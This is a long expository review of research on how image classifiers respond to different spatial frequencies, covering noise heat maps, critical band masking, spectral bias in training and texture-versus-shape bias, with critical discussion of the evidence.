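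To explain the pattern, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original picture from its corrupted version and computed the Fourier transform of the difference. Random noise has a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, and blur mainly changes fine detail, while fog and lowered contrast mostly change coarse content. They tested the explanation by training a network behind a low-pass filter, which forced it to use coarse content. Accuracy rose from 72.7 to 89.3 percent on Gaussian blur and from 67.7 to 74.5 percent on shot noise, but fell from 90.0 to 81.9 percent on fog and from 82.3 to 69.2 percent on lowered contrast. This is better evidence than the spectra alone, because they changed which frequencies the network could use and saw the gains and losses they had predicted.

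The contrast result may have another cause, though. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel the same proportion of the way towards the mean, so the difference between the original and low-contrast pictures is a scaled copy of the original. That difference is mostly low-frequency only because pictures are, and every frequency loses the same fraction of its amplitude. A network trained on noise may have learned to ignore any faint pattern, and in a low-contrast picture all the patterns are faint. The spectrum of the difference can't distinguish this explanation from the one about frequencies.

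The measured trade-off also depends on the file format. On ImageNet pictures with the heaviest fog, Ford and colleagues found that noise training reduced accuracy from 51.0 to 39.6 percent when they applied the fog in memory. On the published version of the same test, which stores its pictures as JPEG files, accuracy fell only from 42.9 to 40.3 percent. JPEG compression adds faint artefacts, which hurt the normally trained network more than the noise-trained one.

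### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues tested whether fog harms classifiers because of the frequencies it disturbs. If it does, training on noise at those frequencies should help. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, generated random noise with matching strength at each frequency, and trained a network on pictures with this "fog noise" added.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
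|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

The heat map showed that the network was less sensitive to low-frequency waves after the training. But the network did worse on real fog at every severity, by 28 points at the highest severity.

Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the energy in photographs is in coarse content. A network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but ignoring coarse content would remove much of the information it needs.

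Another reason is that a spectrum doesn't fully describe a corruption. It gives the amplitude of each wave but not its phase or its relation to the picture. A single bright dot and faint static over the whole picture can have the same flat spectrum, although they look nothing alike. Fog brightens a picture and washes out its contrast, so its effect depends on the picture underneath, while the fog noise was independent of the picture. A network can learn to average out random blotches without learning anything about washed-out pictures. So for mostly fine-grained corruptions, the spectrum is a fair guide to whether noise training will help, but it is a poor guide for mostly coarse ones.

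The trade-off isn't inevitable either. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mix of changes to the pictures, after removing its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. It raised accuracy on fog from 90 to 95 percent and on lowered contrast from 82 to 95 percent, and it also helped with noise. Accuracy fell on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation. On the heat map, the network still did worse than a normally trained one at some frequencies. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a similar result for a network trained first on coarse versions of pictures. That network's errors fell over much of the heat map, most clearly at low to middle frequencies, but rose in part of the middle-to-high range.

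### Critical band masking

Heat maps take far too many trials for a human volunteer, so vision scientists use a quicker test called critical band masking, which Harvey Fletcher developed in 1940 to study hearing. The experimenter adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measures how much a person can tolerate in each. If a little noise in some band ruins performance, the person must be using that band.

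Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave this test to 14 people and 76 networks, using ImageNet pictures to be sorted into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The pictures were greyscale and had 20 percent of their original contrast, which left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. The noise came in seven bands, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest.

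For each band, the researchers found the strength of noise that brought accuracy down to 50 percent. They then fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across the bands and called this curve the observer's channel. Its width at half its height is

bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4)

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve, also in octaves. For people, σ was about 0.42, which gives a bandwidth of 1.00 octave. The centre was at 39.6 cycles per image, so the human channel runs from about 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier experiments had found a similar width for recognising letters and striped patterns.

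The networks' channels were much wider than the human channel, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human channel, although 5.98 octaves is nearly six times as wide. Noise too coarse or too fine to disrupt a person's recognition can therefore still cause a network to misclassify an image.

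The figure of 1.00 octave is less exact than it looks. It comes from fitting one curve to the average of the 14 people's results. Fitting a curve to each person's results and averaging the widths gives 1.43 octaves. The noise bands were also an octave wide, so the experiment could hardly have detected a much narrower channel. But even 1.43 octaves is well below the width of the narrowest network channel.

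Subramanian and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and found that stronger training gave wider channels. This is hard to reconcile with the heat maps, in which adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to fine noise. The 50 percent threshold may partly explain the discrepancy. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures, which is consistent with the table of corruptions above. If a network gets only 55 percent right without noise, a slight disturbance in almost any band will push it below 50, and its channel will look very wide. The paper's supplement lists the network with the 5.98-octave channel among 12 that scored below 50 percent even without noise, so that width is doubtful.

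In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) divided each network's accuracy on noisy, low-contrast pictures by its accuracy on the same low-contrast pictures without noise, to correct for errors it makes even without noise.

### What correlations across networks can establish

Subramanian and colleagues described each channel by its width, its centre and its peak sensitivity to noise. A linear formula using these three numbers explained 51 percent of the variance in shape bias across the 76 networks. Width alone explained 29 percent, and networks with narrower channels relied more on shape. There was no comparable pattern for adversarial robustness across all the networks, but among the adversarially trained ones, the three numbers explained 66 percent of its variance.

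The 51 percent figure shows that channels and shape bias are correlated in this collection of networks, but not that one causes the other. The networks also differ in design, training data and training method, any of which could affect both.

The adversarially trained networks make a cleaner comparison because only the strength of the training varied. We can reasonably conclude that the training changed both their robustness and their measured channels. But anything that changes steadily with the strength of training will correlate with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it. There were also at most ten of these networks, and with ten data points, three unrelated measurements would explain a third of the variance on average. The 66 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the individual fits for width and peak sensitivity passed a strict significance test.

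The correlation also conflicts with Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels. When they repeated the analysis with a weaker and more standard attack, limited to 4/255, the correlation between width and robustness disappeared. They think this is because even lightly trained networks could resist the weaker attack, so the networks differed little in robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later tested the suggestion directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* and found that steering networks towards the human channel did not make them more robust.

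Gavrikov and Keuper eliminated differences in design by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. They measured each network's channel, shape bias and accuracy on filtered pictures. None of these measures predicted performance across the full range of tests, which included ordinary photographs, corrupted ones, sketches and adversarial attacks. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared, which suggests that differences in design had produced some of them. Others held only for adversarially trained networks.

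### Newer networks

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used distillation to try to make a ResNet-34 less sensitive to fine noise. They trained it on ordinary photographs to match both the correct labels and the predictions of a teacher network, which had been trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it picks up edges more reliably than surface texture.

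They tested it with noise centred at 95 percent of the Nyquist limit, or about 106 cycles per image.

| Training of the ResNet-34 | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with fine noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.9% | 44.3% | 29.6 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 57.5% | 12.2 |
| Edge-drawing teacher | 71.1% | 35.6% | 35.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 58.2% | 16.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 64.5% | 1.5 |

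The event-camera teacher more than halved the loss but lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Learning from a teacher trained on edge drawings increased the loss, so emphasizing edges isn't enough to reduce it. Adversarial training almost eliminated the loss, so event cameras aren't necessary. This result agrees with the heat maps and is another reason to doubt that adversarial training makes networks sensitive to noise at more frequencies.

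The benefit was limited to fine noise. At low and middle frequencies, the gap between the distilled network and the normal one narrowed. On ordinary random noise, which covers all frequencies, the distilled network did no better than the normal one and sometimes did worse. Kihara and colleagues attribute this to the distilled network's reliance on edges, whose energy is mostly at low and middle frequencies. The benefit also depended on how well they had trained the normal network. When they trained both networks for longer and with a more varied recipe, the normal network lost 25.3 points and the distilled one lost 21.1, which reduced the gap from 17.4 points to 4.2.

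The exact form of the noise matters even more. Kihara and colleagues selected frequencies in a square ring. The losses were about a hundred times smaller with a circular ring and noise half as strong. Their outer rings also contain more waves than the inner ones, so fine noise has more total energy than coarse noise. The table compares networks fairly, but a loss of 29.6 points can't be compared with a figure from a different test.

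Noise at some frequencies also reduces vision-language models' accuracy more than noise at others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures which frequencies a model detects best in faint patterns, then adds equally strong noise at different frequencies. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies they detected best. The noise also reduced accuracy more than filtering did, as one would expect if added patterns can supply false evidence.

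Other distortions may harm such models more than noise does, however. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compares many kinds of distortion on Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 models. At high severity, the five most harmful distortions for each model included blur, resampling and elastic warping, but no form of added noise. A blur that imitates zooming lowered scores by 9.6 to 12.3 points.

### People and current models

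People used to be far better than networks at recognising distorted pictures. Li and colleagues tested 19 people and 58 models on six artificial distortions, and the best model did far better than the best person on three of them. One covered parts of the picture with stickers, another covered parts with geometric shapes, and the third changed the picture's brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The best model and the best person did about equally well on mosaics, imitation digital glitches and pictures cut into bent vertical lines, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the lines.

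The newer models are more accurate than older ones, but they still make different mistakes from people. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is 0 when two observers fail on the same pictures as often as expected by chance and 1 when they fail on exactly the same ones. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and the newer models, about the same range as for older models.

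Wolff and colleagues blurred images with σ = 2.5 pixels, which raised one large CLIP model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. That blur leaves only about 2 percent of the amplitude at 40 cycles per image, the centre of the frequency channel that Subramanian and colleagues found in people. The model's mistakes were therefore most like people's when the images had almost none of the detail that people seem to rely on.

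Viewing time may explain part of this conflict. The people in Wolff's comparison saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and people rely more on coarser detail at such short exposures. Subramanian's volunteers could look for as long as they liked. The studies also used different methods, one removing frequencies and the other adding noise to them. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the two methods give different results in people too.

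## Spectral bias: which patterns networks learn first

Filtering and added noise test networks that have finished training, but other researchers have followed networks during training to see which patterns they learn first. Their best-known finding is that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. "Frequency" here refers to how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, not to detail in a picture, so the finding doesn't by itself show that networks learn the coarse content of pictures before the fine detail.

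### Slow functions before fast ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a curve made by adding ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. Given a number between 0 and 1, the network had to output the curve's height at that point. It learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the lowest-frequency wave had only a tenth of the amplitude of the highest-frequency one, so greater amplitude doesn't explain the order. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias.

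An image classifier is also a function, but its input is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value. Its function frequency is how rapidly its output rises and falls as the input moves through that space. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks often fit a target function's low frequencies before its high ones.

The Fourier transform of a function with thousands of inputs takes far too much computation, so Xu and colleagues split each label into a slow part and a fast part instead. For each training image, the slow part is an average of all the images' labels that gives more weight to images with similar pixel values, and the fast part is the remainder. They split the network's outputs the same way throughout training, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In every network they tested, the error on the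 slow part fell much sooner.

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) confirmed the bias in more modern classifiers. They moved some probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others, by an amount that followed a wave through the space of images. The CIFAR-10 networks learned slow waves almost immediately but never learned the fastest ones in 250 passes through the training images. Larger networks learned fast waves more readily.

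Fast variation isn't necessarily a fault, however. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also blended one picture gradually into another and recorded how the network's output changed. As training went on, CIFAR-10 networks varied more slowly between two pictures of the same class and faster between pictures of different classes. The most accurate networks had the largest gap between these two rates. This makes sense, because a good classifier has to change its answer sharply where one class ends and another begins.

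### Why some errors shrink faster than others

The mathematics is simplest for a very wide network, whose weights barely move during training. Let y be the list of correct outputs for the training examples and u the list of the network's outputs. If the loss is the squared error and the training steps are small, the error y − u changes according to

d(y − u)/dt = −η K (y − u)

where η is the learning rate and K is a table called the neural tangent kernel. The entry in row i and column j gives how strongly training on example j changes the output for example i. In a very wide network, K stays nearly constant.

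Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K, keep their shape during training and only shrink. If εₖ is the size of pattern k and λₖ is its eigenvalue, the solution is

εₖ(t) = εₖ(0) exp(−η λₖ t)

so a pattern with a large eigenvalue disappears quickly. *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) goes through the same derivation.

Four training examples arranged in a ring show why slowly varying patterns usually have larger eigenvalues. Suppose that training on an example corrects its own output at a rate of 0.55 and moves the output of each of its two neighbours in the same direction at a rate of 0.225. If the errors are [1, 1, 1, 1], training on the neighbours adds to the correction, and each error shrinks at a rate of 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 1. If the errors are [1, −1, 1, −1], training on the neighbours works against the correction, and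 each error shrinks at a rate of only 0.55 − 0.225 − 0.225 = 0.1.

These two rates are the eigenvalues. With η = 1, an error falls to 1 percent of its starting size when exp(−λt) = 0.01, or t = 4.6/λ. That takes about 4.6 units of time for the slow pattern and 46 for the fast one. When the error in the slow pattern has fallen to 1 percent, the error in the fast pattern is still at 63 percent.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for training data spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of cycles around the circle, so learning time should grow as k². In tests on several networks, with up to ten hidden layers, the measured exponent was between 1.94 and 2.15. In another demonstration, a network learned a wave with k = 4 after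 50 epochs but needed about 22,000 epochs, or 440 times as long, to add one with k = 14. The k² rule predicts a factor of about 12. The rule therefore predicts the order of learning better than the time it takes.

Whether a network learns slowly varying patterns first depends on the network and the data. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that, for any distribution of training data and a wide enough network, error patterns with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. But slowly varying patterns don't always have the larger eigenvalues. Basri and colleagues showed that a simple network without bias terms (adjustable constants added inside the network) can learn a wave with four cycles around a circle but not one with three. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) describes a case where the eigenvalues are proportional to h²k² exp(−h²k²/2), where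 k is the frequency and h is a constant. These eigenvalues rise with k before they fall, and in one example the part with k = 5 converged before the part with k = 1.

The strength of the bias also depends on the network's nonlinear step. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains that setting negative values to zero, a common choice, weakens the bias because it puts sharp bends in the function.

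The arrangement of the data can also weaken spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to learn a wave along a flower-shaped curve. The network learned fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals. Points far apart along a winding curve can be close together in the surrounding space, so a function may vary quickly along the curve but slowly in that space.

### Function frequency and image frequency

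Xu and colleagues state that they mean the frequency of the function a network learns, not the frequencies within an image, but the two are easy to confuse. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, define the two separately and then say that networks learn from low to high in both. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, say that misconceptions about the two are widespread. They argue that the low-to-high order holds for function frequency but not necessarily for image frequency.

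A detector for a one-pixel checkerboard shows the difference. It adds the pixels on the light squares and subtracts those on the dark squares:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …

As an image changes steadily in any direction in pixel space, the detector's output changes steadily too, without reversing. Only a constant function is smoother. Yet the detector responds only to the finest detail the pixel grid can hold, not to overall brightness or other coarse content.

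A function can also vary rapidly while depending only on the coarsest property of an image, its mean brightness. If m is the mean brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), sin(100m) goes through about 16 cycles as m rises from 0 to 1, so it would probably be hard to learn.

Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks learn fine image detail last. That assumption underlies some proposals to treat late-learned detail as a sign that a network has memorised an image.

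### What would connect the two

Networks would tend to learn coarse content first if it varied more between photographs than fine detail did and was also useful for predicting the label.

The effect of variation is easiest to work out for a linear classifier. Suppose it multiplies the amplitude of each wave in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the wave's amplitude, and the output changes by the weight change times the amplitude, so the speed of learning is proportional to the squared amplitude. A wave at 16 cycles per image typically has a sixteenth of the amplitude of a wave at 1 cycle, so it would take 256 times as long to learn, even if both were equally useful. Detectors for the two waves are equally smooth functions, so the delay comes entirely from the amplitudes in the photographs.

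Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, made a related prediction about finished networks. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a simple linear convolutional network with L layers, they showed that this penalty is equivalent to one proportional to

Σ |v_f|^(2/L)

where v_f is the network's overall weight on the wave at frequency f.

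Suppose the network has to output 1 for a picture containing two waves, one of amplitude 10 and one of amplitude 1. With one layer, the penalty is on the squared weights, and the solution with the smallest penalty uses both waves, with weights in a ratio of 10 to 1. Adding a second layer changes the penalty to one on the absolute weights, which is smallest when the network puts a weight of 0.1 on the strong wave and ignores the weak one. Deeper networks should therefore rely more on the frequencies that are strong in their training images.

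Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ordinary nonlinear networks and found that the networks' sensitivity to different frequencies followed the spectrum of the training images, for both normal and high-pass-filtered CIFAR-10. The match was closer in deeper networks and in those with more weight decay. Filtering the training images changed the sensitivity, so a built-in preference for coarse content can't fully explain it.

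This seems to conflict with the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, in which a CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The results may differ because Godfrey and colleagues measured the slope of the output, which describes its response to a tiny change, while Yin and colleagues used much stronger waves. Neither method measures which frequencies a network learned first.

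Wang and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments with filtered CIFAR-10 pictures were described earlier, also examined the order of learning. They trained one ResNet-18 on the correct labels and another on randomly shuffled labels, and tested both during training on low-pass versions of the training images. After one epoch, the network trained on correct labels classified around 40 percent of the coarsest versions correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network trained on shuffled labels barely learned to classify these versions, although it eventually memorised the original pictures.

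Both networks trained on the same pictures, so the energy at each frequency was the same. A network therefore doesn't learn coarse content early just because that content is strong; the content must help predict the label. The result also fits spectral bias. Random labels often differ between similar pictures, so the network trained on them had to learn a function that varies quickly, and it needed 300 epochs instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy.

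Wang and colleagues suggest that the network with shuffled labels treated coarse and fine content equally, but this is less certain. A network that has memorised its answers may fail after almost any change to a picture, so failing on blurred pictures doesn't prove that it memorised the pictures by their fine detail.

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, combine the two conditions in one theory. They studied a two-layer linear convolutional network, assuming small starting weights and slow training. Such a network learns from the average image of each class. It learns the broadest differences between these averages first, and for each difference it uses only the strongest frequencies, which may be low or high. Pinson and colleagues call this the dominant frequency bias.

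This theory suggests another reason why networks usually learn coarse content first. The hairs in a dog's fur fall in different places in different photographs, so they mostly cancel out when many dog photographs are averaged, while a green background or a dark central shape may remain. But nonlinear networks can detect a fine pattern wherever it appears in an image, so they can probably learn texture earlier than the theory predicts.

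Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the connection by holding function frequency fixed and changing only image frequency. They again disturbed the labels with a wave, but this time the disturbance depended on how much of one ripple a picture contained. Networks learned it most readily when the ripple was coarse, which supports the claim that coarse content is easier for these networks to learn. The researchers suggest several possible causes without choosing between them: training examples may cover the coarse directions more densely, fine ripples may be too weak in photographs, or the convolutional design may favour coarse ones.

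### Frequency shortcuts

Networks may also learn to recognise a class from a small, scattered set of frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, call such sets frequency shortcuts. They kept only 5 percent of the frequencies in pictures of container ships, and a network still recognised the ships. When they kept only the same frequencies in pictures of other things, the network tended to classify those as container ships too. They found a similar result for Siamese cats with a different set of frequencies.

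To find these sets, they removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. This method can miss frequencies that matter only in combination, and it is slow. They estimated that analysing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 354 days on one graphics processor.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) reduced this to about nine days with a hierarchical search:

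1. Divide the frequencies of an ImageNet picture into large patches of 56 by 56, and randomly select 60 percent of the patches. Repeat this to get many candidate sets.
2. Filter a sample of training images so that only one candidate set remains, and measure the network's loss on each class. Do this for every set.
3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the surviving sets into smaller patches, select 60 percent of those at random, and test again. Continue until the patches are 2 by 2.

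After six rounds, the final set for each class contains about 5 percent (0.6⁶) of all frequencies. Four rounds are enough for the smaller CIFAR-10 images, leaving about 15 percent. Because each test keeps many frequencies together, the search can find useful combinations.

The researchers then filtered new test images and counted a class as having a shortcut if the network recognised more than a chosen share of its images. Both convolutional networks and transformers had shortcuts for some ImageNet classes, but for many others they recognised almost none of the filtered images. Using new images guards against sets of frequencies that worked on the training images by luck. But the test ignores false alarms, so a network that labelled every picture filtered in a certain way "zebra" would appear to have a zebra shortcut. The test also shows only that a set of frequencies is sufficient for recognition,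 not that the network relies on it when the rest of the picture is present.

The shortcuts nevertheless help explain how networks perform on new kinds of pictures. Most of them corresponded to textures, which fits the texture bias that other researchers have reported. Networks with shortcuts could do well on unfamiliar test sets that kept most of the texture, but the shortcuts made drawings, cartoons and other renditions harder to recognise. A pencil sketch of a cat, for example, may have only an outline, without the fur visible in a photograph. A network may therefore score well on altered photographs only because the alteration left the shortcut intact.

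The exact frequencies matter less than the pattern they form. When the researchers repeated the search on CIFAR-10, they sometimes found different frequencies for the same class. The filtered pictures of aeroplanes, for example, contained similar stripes at different angles.

### When coarse content is the shortcut

The misleading part of an image is sometimes its coarse structure rather than its fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the answer depends mainly on texture, such as identifying fabrics, ground surfaces and types of tissue under a microscope. They trained networks on ordinary images, then removed one narrow frequency band at a time from the test images. Most of the networks' accuracy depended on a few of the lowest bands.

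This measurement alone would be weak evidence, because removing a low-frequency band changes a picture more than removing a high-frequency one, and the network might fail only because the result is unlike its training images.

Şirin and colleagues therefore also trained and tested new networks on pictures without the lowest frequency bands. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percent on ordinary test images, up to 40 percent on images with added fog, which mainly disturbs coarse content, and up to 8 percent on objects photographed against new kinds of background. The fine detail was more useful for classification, but networks trained on complete pictures hadn't made full use of it. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to background features such as shading and camera effects, which are few and easy to learn.

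On CIFAR-10, the same treatment raised accuracy by only 0.6 percent, little more than the variation between training runs. This suggests that the benefit of removing coarse content depends on the task. Large models trained on broad collections of images could reduce the problem on the texture tasks, but some still relied too much on low frequencies.

### Low frequencies or simple features?

These results are hard to reconcile with a rule that networks always learn low image frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested that rule directly by creating four datasets of artificial images. In each dataset, the images in one class contained only one frequency band, while those in the other classes contained several. A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies.

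In that last case, the network could instead have recognised the class by its lack of coarse content, since every other class had some. Either way, it didn't need to learn a coarse pattern from that class before recognising it.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found that, in a set of ten ImageNet classes, networks learned zebras and hummingbirds early. Zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird pictures had unusually little energy at almost every frequency. They concluded that networks first learn whatever frequencies most clearly distinguish a class.

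In the texture tasks, however, the networks relied mainly on the lower frequencies, even though the higher ones were more useful for telling the classes apart. Whether a network relies on a feature therefore depends on how easy the feature is to learn as well as how useful it is. Ease of learning depends on how strong the feature is, how consistently it appears and how simply it relates to the label.

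"Simple features first" thus fits the evidence better than "low frequencies first", including the aircraft, zebras and tissue samples for which fine detail matters. But it explains little if "simple" just means "learned early". To make predictions, researchers need a measure of simplicity that they can calculate before training. They can use the eigenvalues of the kernel for very wide networks, and the strongest frequencies in the differences between class averages for the linear networks that Pinson and colleagues studied. Nobody has an equally precise measure for the networks that people actually use, and *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) still describes spectral bias itself as a hypothesis about how large networks learn.

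## Texture, shape and local structure

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that networks recognise objects more by surface pattern than by outline. The researchers first tested black silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than convolutional networks did. But the networks had learned only from photographs, so they may have done worse because the drawings looked unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture belonged to different categories.

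### The cue-conflict experiment

The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. It also used 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every one of these source pictures correctly.

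A method called style transfer then combined a shape picture with a texture picture. It adjusts a new image until a trained network responds to it in two ways at once. The network's responses at each position must resemble its responses to the shape picture, and its Gram matrix must resemble that of the texture picture. The entry of the Gram matrix for filters i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. If one filter responds [2, 0, 1] at three positions and another responds [3, 0, 0], the entry is 6. Rearranging the positions to give [0, 1, 2] and [0, 0, 3] also gives 6. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where, so it can capture an elephant's wrinkles without its outline.

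This produced 1,280 pictures, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a real conflict. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ counts the answers that matched the shape and nₜ counts those that matched the texture.

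| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For example, the ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent for a picture of a cat with elephant skin, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat. But the size of the bias depended on how the pictures were made, and the networks preferred texture less strongly when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures.

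### Shape bias and accuracy

The formula leaves out every trial in which the answer matched neither cue. Suppose a model sees 100 pictures and names the shape in 8, the texture in 2 and something else in 90. Its shape bias is 80 percent, although it recognises hardly anything. A second model that names the shape in 60 pictures and the texture in 40 has a lower shape bias, 60 percent, although it recognises the shape more than seven times as often.

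This happens with real networks too. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had learned its features by predicting which way up a picture was. The second network's shape bias was 32.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the first, but it named the shape in 14.2 percent of the pictures, compared with 13.5 percent. Its shape bias was higher because it gave fewer texture answers, 29.8 percent compared with 48.2 percent.

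The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test allows. The ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the test considers only a few categories. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when every class counted, convolutional networks named the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Those averages imply a shape bias of 16 percent with all classes and 40 percent with the restricted list.

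The human score may also be too high. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shapes and textures in these pictures, agreement between people was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people mostly went by shape even when told to go by texture, and concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore. People may also have gone by shape because many of the textures were hard to recognise.

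### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks can learn shape when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on large letters made of small letters, and the networks learned to identify the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. This suggests that the texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

Random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8 percent of its area. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline, so fur becomes the more reliable clue. Using central crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Hermann and colleagues then kept random cropping but added other changes to the training pictures one after another.

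| Training of the ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
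| More frequent changes | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network counts as shape-biased, although it identified the shape in fewer than half of the pictures. In this case, at least, the higher score came partly from identifying the shape more often.

The network's design made much less difference. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, lowered shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. Ordinary networks hold more information about shape than their answers reflect. A linear classifier using the output of a late layer of a standard ResNet-50 identified the correct shape in 66 percent of the conflict pictures, compared with 6 percent for guessing.

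A preference for texture isn't necessarily a fault. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters sampled more widely spaced points, which makes it more shape-biased. The second network scored 3.1 points higher on sketches and 2.1 points higher on silhouettes, but its accuracy on dog breeds was 45.0 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the standard network. The loss of texture information may not be the whole reason, even though breeds differ in their coats, because the two networks did equally well on a set of pure textures.

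### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict experiment has three design faults:

- The "texture" also includes colour and small pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more texture evidence than shape evidence.
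- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to look for outlines.

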